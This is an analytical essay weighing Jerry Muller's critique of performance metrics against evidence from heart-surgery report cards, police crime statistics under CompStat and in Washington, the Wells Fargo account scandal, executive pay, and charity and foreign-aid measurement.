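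One of the 27 studies is directly relevant to Muller's distinction between diagnosis and punishment. Hospitals in Ontario received their bypass results confidentially before the results were published. Risk-adjusted deaths fell by 29 percent after the confidential reports began, a faster decline than in the rest of Canada, but did not fall further after publication. This is the best evidence here for Muller's view that surgeons can learn from comparisons without public exposure, though hospitals may have made the easiest improvements before the results became public.

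Muller relies on Paula Chatterjee and Karen Joynt's 2014 review of whether quality measures in heart care help patients. A 2015 article, *The year of transparency*, draws on the same review and treats internal feedback and public reporting as separate ways to improve care. It notes that some comparisons of states with and without public reporting showed no difference in outcomes. These comparisons cast doubt on whether report cards help patients, but they don't establish that report cards generally increase deaths.

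### Protecting the hardest cases

New York changed its rules to remove some of the temptation. Starting with patients discharged in 2006, the state's public reports on heart surgery excluded anyone in cardiogenic shock, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and blood pressure falls dangerously low. Surgery may be the best chance for some of these patients, but the New York State Department of Health acknowledged that its data do not always capture how great their risk is. The exclusion removed 610 operations, or 1 percent of the total, from the reports for 2013–2015.

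New York made a similar change to its reports on angioplasty. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) reports that doctors then performed more angioplasties on patients in shock, and fewer of these patients died in the hospital. This fits the idea that fear of a bad score had been keeping doctors from treating them. Some of that fear remained, since nearly two-thirds of the cardiologists who answered a later survey in New York and Massachusetts said they had avoided an angioplasty at least twice because a bad result might hurt their published record.

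Doctors in New York still used angioplasty for shock less often than doctors in states without reporting, as Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues (2019) note in *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support*. One possible reason is that reviewers could later decide that a patient had not met the definition of shock, and the death would then count on the doctor's record. Singh and colleagues also studied devices that help a failing heart pump blood. From 2005 to 2011, 31.9 percent of patients in shock received one in New York and Massachusetts, compared with 35.4 percent in five northeastern states without reporting. The gap grew after statistical adjustment. But among patients whose shock came with a heart attack, death rates were similar in the two groups of states, so it is unclear whether using the devices more often would have saved these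 patients.

Another fix, which Dranove and colleagues suggested in 2003, is to count everyone with a disease instead of only those who have a procedure. In the worked example, a report on all 100 patients would show 4.9 deaths if the surgeon refused the ten and 2.4 if the surgeon operated, so refusing them would no longer improve the surgeon's record. This approach would suit hospitals better than individual surgeons, since no single surgeon is responsible for every patient who arrives with a heart attack.

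Doctors elsewhere have not always reacted as New York's did. Britain began publishing results for individual angioplasty doctors in 2012. Kelham and colleagues describe their group's study of more than 120,000 London patients, in which deaths within 30 days were 35 percent lower after publication, even though the patients were older and sicker than before. They found no sign that doctors were avoiding risky cases. But the study had no comparison group. A Japanese study that had one, *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care*, matched 135 hospitals that joined a public reporting project with 135 that did not, and found no significant difference in the trend in heart attack deaths.

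In their August 2026 review, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues still found modest gains in some outcomes alongside signs that surgeons avoid high-risk patients. They recommend better risk adjustment and less punitive use of the results. Because the review is narrative and has no formal assessment of bias, it cannot establish how the gains compare with the harm.

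### Bonuses and time limits

Muller claims more broadly that rewards tied to measured performance often fail in medicine. There is fairly good evidence of this from one large American program, which paid hospitals partly according to quality measures. A 2012 study, included by Campanella and colleagues, found that the bonuses had made no detectable difference to survival. After six years, 11.82 percent of patients at participating hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 11.74 percent at other hospitals.

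Muller's two stories about time limits are closer to anecdote, a weakness that Undark's *Measure for Measure* (2018) finds in other parts of the book. In the first, he writes that hospitals kept patients alive after failed operations for "the requisite thirty days" to lower surgeons' reported death rates, in a passage that Collini quotes in the London Review of Books. A fixed cutoff does give hospitals a reason to do this, and it may have happened in individual cases.

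But simply keeping a patient in the hospital past day 30 would not exclude the death under the rule in New York's 2018 report. The state counts every death during the hospital stay in which the operation took place, however long, so a death in the hospital on day 45 still counts. It also counts deaths after discharge within 30 days of surgery. Mittel, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Use of 90-day mortality does not change assessment of hospital quality*, found that a 90-day cutoff did not change the assessment of New York's hospitals. If a few hospitals had been postponing many deaths until after day 30, they should have looked worse at day 90.

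In the early 2000s, England's Department of Health penalized hospitals whose emergency patients waited more than four hours. Muller writes that some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside and counted the wait only from when they came inside, which would shorten the recorded wait but not the real one. But "some hospitals" could mean a few or many, and ambulances also queue when an emergency department is simply full. A fair test of the target would compare the whole wait, from the ambulance's arrival, before and after the penalties began.

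### The catheter checklist

Muller also describes a successful use of metrics. Doctors in intensive care often insert a tube called a central line into a large vein in the neck or chest to deliver medicines and fluids, and bacteria can enter the blood along the tube. Infections fell drastically after a project in Michigan gave hospital staff a checklist of five procedures and collected infection rates so that hospitals could compare their results.

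According to the London Review of Books, Muller argues that the project succeeded because it appealed to doctors' professional standards and their wish for their peers' respect, rather than threatening them with penalties for missing a target set from outside. The number was also clearly useful, since a hospital with many infections could check whether its staff were following the five steps.

It is less clear that publicity would have spoiled the effort. Campanella and colleagues summarize a study of a later national program against the same infections, in which intensive care units in states that required public reporting reduced infections more in the first six months than units in other states. Another study in their review found no improvement in infection rates in states with reporting laws. Neither result suggests that public reporting did harm here, perhaps because following the checklist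 is a much more practical way to avoid an infection than refusing a patient.

The checklist's contribution is also uncertain. England later tried to repeat the result in a program called Matching Michigan. Infections fell there too, but they had already been falling as hospitals across the country worked to control them.

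## Crime figures, sales quotas and charity overheads

Police officers, bank employees and charities all write the records used to judge them or their superiors. After a break-in, a police officer decides whether to record a burglary or a trespass, and a rise in burglaries may hurt the commander's chances of promotion. The officer has more freedom than a hospital, which can do little to disguise a patient's death. Bank employees open the accounts that count toward their own quotas, and charities sort their own spending into "programs" and "overhead". Military officers likewise reported the body count in Vietnam, and teachers altered test answers.

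### CompStat

William Bratton introduced CompStat, short for "compare statistics", after he became New York's police commissioner in 1994. Analysts map recent crimes by computer, and at regular meetings the department's chiefs question precinct commanders about their figures. *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026) lists four principles behind the system: accurate and timely information, rapid deployment, effective tactics, and follow-up that holds commanders accountable.

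The first three amount to what Muller calls diagnostic use. The fourth gives commanders a personal stake in the number. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) quotes an officer who retired in 2003 calling CompStat "the big thing for commanders keeping their positions and getting promoted". The meetings concentrate on "index crimes", a short list of serious offenses such as robbery and burglary. Other cities copied the system, and in a 2011 survey 79 percent of the 166 police agencies that replied were using it.

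Police can lower a crime figure by not writing the report. Adrian Schoolcraft, a Brooklyn officer, secretly taped roll calls at which supervisors told whole shifts not to take a robbery report if the victim was unwilling to come back to the station. The department suspended him without pay. Its internal investigation later supported his claims, according to The Village Voice's *The NYPD Tapes Confirmed*.

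Officers can also downgrade an offense. Retired officers told Eterno and his colleagues of a commander who might "suggest" that a burglary was a trespass, and of a robbery that became two misdemeanors, a larceny and an assault. A third method is to undervalue stolen goods. In New York, theft of property worth more than $1,000 is generally grand larceny, a felony, so an officer who values a stolen $1,200 laptop at $900 removes a serious crime from the count.

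Police want arrest numbers, by contrast, to rise. Sparrow (2015), in *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization*, groups arrests with citations and street searches as measures of "enforcement productivity", which show that officers are working hard but little about what the work achieves. In The American Interest, Muller retells an account by Ed Burns, a former Baltimore detective who co-created the television series *The Wire*. Burns wanted to build a case patiently against the city's top drug dealers, but his superiors preferred to arrest five teenagers a day on street corners. Each arrest counts the same, so five a day adds up to 1,250 over 250 working days, while an investigation lasting several years produces one.

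According to the London Review of Books, Muller says that British police call this habit of pursuing easily solved crimes "skewing". It is a form of creaming. But Burns's story is one detective's account, and street arrests may have some value to people who live beside a drug market, although a count of arrests can't show whether they do.

### What surveys and audits found

In March 2012 Eterno and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 4,069 retired New York officers on a department register. They received 1,962 replies (48 percent) and analyzed 1,770 of them by date of retirement.

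| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of reports changed to improve the figures | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Knew of five or more instances | 15.4% | 13.4% | 28.5% |
| Pressure to downgrade index crimes (1–10) | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to report crime accurately (1–10) | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

Almost a third of the officers who left before CompStat existed knew of altered reports, so the practice predates the system. The share rose only slightly in CompStat's first years, when pressure for accuracy also increased. It jumped among officers who retired under Mayor Michael Bloomberg, when pressure to downgrade crimes grew and pressure for accuracy fell. Distortion rose with the pressure, as Campbell's law predicts, and how managers ran CompStat seems to have mattered more than the system itself.

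The survey can't show what share of crime reports were altered. The question was about "personal knowledge", which Eterno and colleagues concede could come from a third person, and officers who retired in the 1980s had had more time to forget. An earlier survey by Eterno and Silverman, of about 500 retired officers ranked captain and above, has the same limits. According to HuffPost, that survey and interviews with more than 40 officers supplied much of the evidence for their book *The Crime Numbers Game*.

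Their research and press coverage of Schoolcraft's tapes led Commissioner Raymond Kelly to order an outside review in 2011 (Morganteen, 2013). Kelly chose three former federal prosecutors, one of whom died before they finished. The other two called the department's auditing "robust" and "professional", according to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013). They also concluded that misclassified reports might have an appreciable effect on some crime rates, and recommended regular checks by outsiders. Eterno and colleagues object that the reviewers examined the auditing system but not the written complaints.

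The Chicago Office of Inspector General (2023) compared officers' narratives with the offense codes in a sample of assault-related reports and found that only 3.1 percent had the wrong code. It did not check whether the narratives were true, and an audit of finished reports also misses any crime that nobody wrote down.

For its 2014 report, *Crime-recording: making the victim count*, the police inspectorate for England and Wales examined more than 8,000 crimes that the public had reported to the 43 police forces and checked whether each one had been recorded. About 19 percent had not, which implied more than 800,000 unrecorded crimes a year. The unrecorded share was 33 percent for violence and 26 percent for sexual offenses.

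The inspectors blamed much of this on poor training, weak supervision and heavy workloads. Pressure to meet targets also contributed. In a survey of police staff, 39 percent of those who made recording decisions said that performance or other pressures were distorting those decisions. The government had scrapped its national police targets in 2010, but many forces had kept their own. Recording has since improved, and by the early 2020s inspectors estimated that forces were recording about 92 percent of the crimes they should.

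### Was New York's fall in crime real?

Franklin Zimring, a criminologist at Berkeley, compared New York's police figures with independent records. In *The City That Became Safe* (2012), he checked homicides against health department death records and car thefts against insurance claims. For robbery, he checked whether killings during robberies had fallen along with reported robberies. The trends matched well enough to persuade him that the large fall in crime was real.

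Bratton defends the figures with similar logic, as The Society Pages discusses. Car thefts fell by about 90 percent after 1993, and victims need an accurate police report to claim on their insurance. Homicides fell by 76 percent, from 1,951 in 1993 to 471 in 2009. Grand larceny, the easiest of these to downgrade, fell by only about 55 percent. If false records had produced most of the decline, grand larceny should have fallen the most.

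The review *The Crime Numbers Game*, in Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books, describes Eterno and Silverman's book as in "direct conflict" with Zimring's. Their accounts of the figures are easier to reconcile than that suggests. Murder and car theft fell too far for manipulated records to explain, but those declines can't show whether officers were recording assaults honestly after 2002. Zimring also credits CompStat with part of the fall in crime, but his checks on the data can't establish this, because crime also fell in many other places in the 1990s.

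Eterno and colleagues note that emergency room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while police reported a substantial decline in assaults. But the hospital data include only 224 visits for gun assaults in 1999, when New York had more than 600 murders, so they must have missed many shootings. Some of the later rise may therefore reflect better hospital records.

The New York Police Department's own audits still change its crime figures after they are announced. In 2025 Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch announced that transit crime had fallen in the first half of the year, but the department later checked its figures and found a rise of about 1.5 percent, according to Gothamist's *Crime is mostly down in NYC*.

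### The Washington inquiries

Washington's police adopted parts of CompStat in 2002. In August 2025 President Trump took temporary control of the department, which he justified partly by alleging that its officials had manipulated crime figures. Every later inquiry into the figures has therefore had political consequences.

*Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, draws on interviews with eight current or suspended district commanders. The department's daily public report covers only nine kinds of felony. Commanders testified that Chief Pamela Smith berated them when the counts of those felonies rose, and that her command staff pushed them toward lesser charges outside the nine. One described a shooting in which nobody was hit. The commander had reported it as assault with a dangerous weapon, but a superior insisted on "endangerment with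 a firearm", which the daily report leaves out.

The testimony is consistent and detailed, but the commanders were also accountable for the figures, so they had a reason to blame the chief. Smith, who announced her resignation that December, has repeatedly denied manipulating statistics. The committee's Democrats replied within a week, arguing in a report that crime really had fallen significantly since 2023.

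A 554-page internal police report led the department to propose firing 13 senior officials, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*. The Washington Examiner's *MPD removes top officials in department restructuring* reports that one commander is accused of reclassifying 390 thefts as "taking property without a right", a misdemeanor. The investigators concluded that pressure had led some officials to break the rules, but they did not find that Smith had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. The disciplinary cases were still open in late July 2026.

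That month the D.C. Office of the Inspector General found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of the department's controls. The department had closed its independent review unit in about 2013 and never replaced it, and authorized users could change an approved report without telling the officer who wrote it. Fields (2026), in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*, notes that the inspection did not indicate fraud or intent. This does not rule out either, because the inspectors did not set out to test whether past figures were accurate.

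The size of the error is still unknown. Homicides, which are hard to hide, have fallen every year since 2023. But the police union points out that figures sent to the FBI showed violent crime rising by about 2 percent in 2024, while the department reported a 28 percent fall, according to The Washington Times (2026). The two systems define and count offenses differently, which easily explains different totals, but opposite trends are harder to explain that way unless offenses that only the FBI counts as violent were becoming more common. Downgrading would produce that pattern, but so could a real change in the kinds of crime committed.

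The department accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations and expects a new review unit to be fully working by the start of 2027. It did not agree to compare emergency calls with the resulting crime reports, which is a pity because a similar check exposed the missing crimes in England and Wales.

### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo wanted each customer to hold several of its products, since a customer with a credit card and a mortgage brings in more money than one with only a checking account. It measured this by the number of accounts and gave branch employees sales quotas. According to Muller, as quoted in the London Review of Books, employees who missed a quota had to work extra hours without pay and risked losing their jobs.

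Most Wells Fargo employees with sales quotas could not meet them honestly. Thousands opened accounts or ordered cards without asking the customer, and some created PINs to enroll people in online services. The new accounts counted toward the quota whether or not anyone wanted them, and some customers paid fees on accounts they didn't know they had. The bank later estimated that its employees might have opened as many as 3.5 million unauthorized accounts.

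In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received $100 million, Los Angeles $50 million and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, $35 million. The bank had fired about 5,300 employees over the previous five years or so, not when the scandal broke, as the London Review of Books says. The correct timing strengthens Muller's case, because it shows that managers had years of evidence that the quotas were producing fraud. They punished the employees and kept the quotas until after the scandal, which fits Muller's own definition of metric fixation.

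Muller dates the scheme to 2011, but in 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations and admitted to misconduct going back to 2002. The Federal Reserve had already imposed a harsher penalty in February 2018, when it barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until the bank improved its risk management. The limit lasted until June 2025.

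### Piece rates and executive pay

Muller concedes that pay for measured results can work when a task is simple and repetitive and people do it mainly for the money. The economist Edward Lazear studied an example in *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000). In 1994 and 1995, Safelite, which replaces car windshields, moved its installers from hourly wages to a payment for each windshield, with a guaranteed minimum. Output per worker rose by 44 percent and pay by about 10 percent. About half of the increase in output came from the same people working faster, and most of the rest probably came from the company attracting and keeping more productive workers.

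Safelite's installers might have rushed the work, but customers with badly fitted windshields soon complained, and the original installer had to replace the windshield without extra pay. Opening bank accounts is also simple, repetitive work, yet quotas failed badly at Wells Fargo, where many customers did not know that employees had opened accounts in their names and so could not complain as Safelite's customers did.

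Executives' decisions are harder to check because their results can take years to appear. Muller argues that executives whose pay depends on current profits or share prices neglect the future. A chief executive can raise this quarter's profit by cutting research or maintenance and may leave before the damage shows, much as a commander in Vietnam could leave an unpacified district to a successor. In his essay in The American Interest, Muller supports this by citing management scholars, who argue, for example, that companies favor projects with predictable returns, but he does not estimate how much investment is lost.

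Other researchers have supplied better evidence. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, and about 80 percent said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen (2017) studied what companies did, which is stronger evidence than what executives say they would do. They found that investment growth slowed in the quarters when chief executives' shares vested, meaning that they became free to sell them. Companies had usually fixed the vesting dates years earlier, so current business conditions were unlikely to explain their timing.

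The Cato Institute, in a critical review of Muller's book, replies that share prices tend to reflect a company's long-term value, since investors buy a share for its expected future returns. This objection is fair only when investors can see what an executive has cut. The economist Steven Kaplan objects more broadly that critics have accused American companies of short-termism for decades, yet profits have not suffered as they should have if the critics were right. Pay tied to short-term numbers probably distorts some investment decisions, but nobody has shown that it holds back the economy as a whole, as Muller suggests it might.

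### Charity overheads and foreign aid

A charity has no profit figure, so donors often look at its overhead ratio, the share of spending that goes to administration and fundraising. Suppose two charities each spend $1 million teaching children to read, and lessons cost $900 a child. The first spends 10 percent on overhead and teaches 1,000 children, of whom 100 learn to read. The second spends 25 percent, partly on training tutors and tracking which lessons work. It teaches only 833 children, but 250 of them learn to read. The first charity has the lower overhead ratio but spends $10,000 for each child who learns to read, compared with $4,000 at the second.

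A very high overhead ratio can still reveal a charity that spends most of its donations on raising more. Pressure to keep the ratio low does harm when it leads charities to put off buying computers or training staff, and it also tempts them to relabel costs. In a study of more than 220,000 American tax returns, researchers at the Urban Institute and Indiana University found that over a third of charities reported no fundraising costs and one in eight reported no management costs, although few organizations can operate without any management costs. Muller adds in Chief Executive's *The Industries That Overly Rely On Performance Metrics* that foundations' demands for standardized data add administrative costs, so a donor can raise a charity's overhead ratio and make it look wasteful.

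Foreign aid agencies also struggle to show what their money achieves. Andrew Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development (USAID) from 2001 to 2006, complained of "Obsessive Measurement Disorder", the belief that counting everything will produce better policy. Much of the agency's work aimed to build lasting capacity, such as a health ministry that could run its own clinics after the Americans left. Nobody had a valid way to measure that capacity, as a USAID official quoted by Muller acknowledged, so the agency counted workshops and attendees. Natsios argued that pressure to measure results favors projects with quick, countable results over those that might change a country most.

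Defenders of measurement can reply that a count of workshops measures activity, and that donors should measure results instead. The case for this is unusually strong in aid, because the people it is meant to help neither pay for it nor vote for the government that does, so a useless training course can run for years. In *Cash on Delivery* (2010), Nancy Birdsall and William Savedoff proposed that donors pay recipient governments a fixed sum for each independently verified unit of a result, such as one more child who finishes primary school and takes a test, and let those governments choose the methods.

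Gavi, an international vaccine fund, shows why outside checks matter. It paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating. Stephen Lim and colleagues (2008) compared these reports with household surveys and estimated the true increase at 7.4 million children, about half of the 13.9 million that governments had reported. Natsios's complaint is harder to answer for a project such as an honest court system, which may take decades to build and can't be measured by a household survey.
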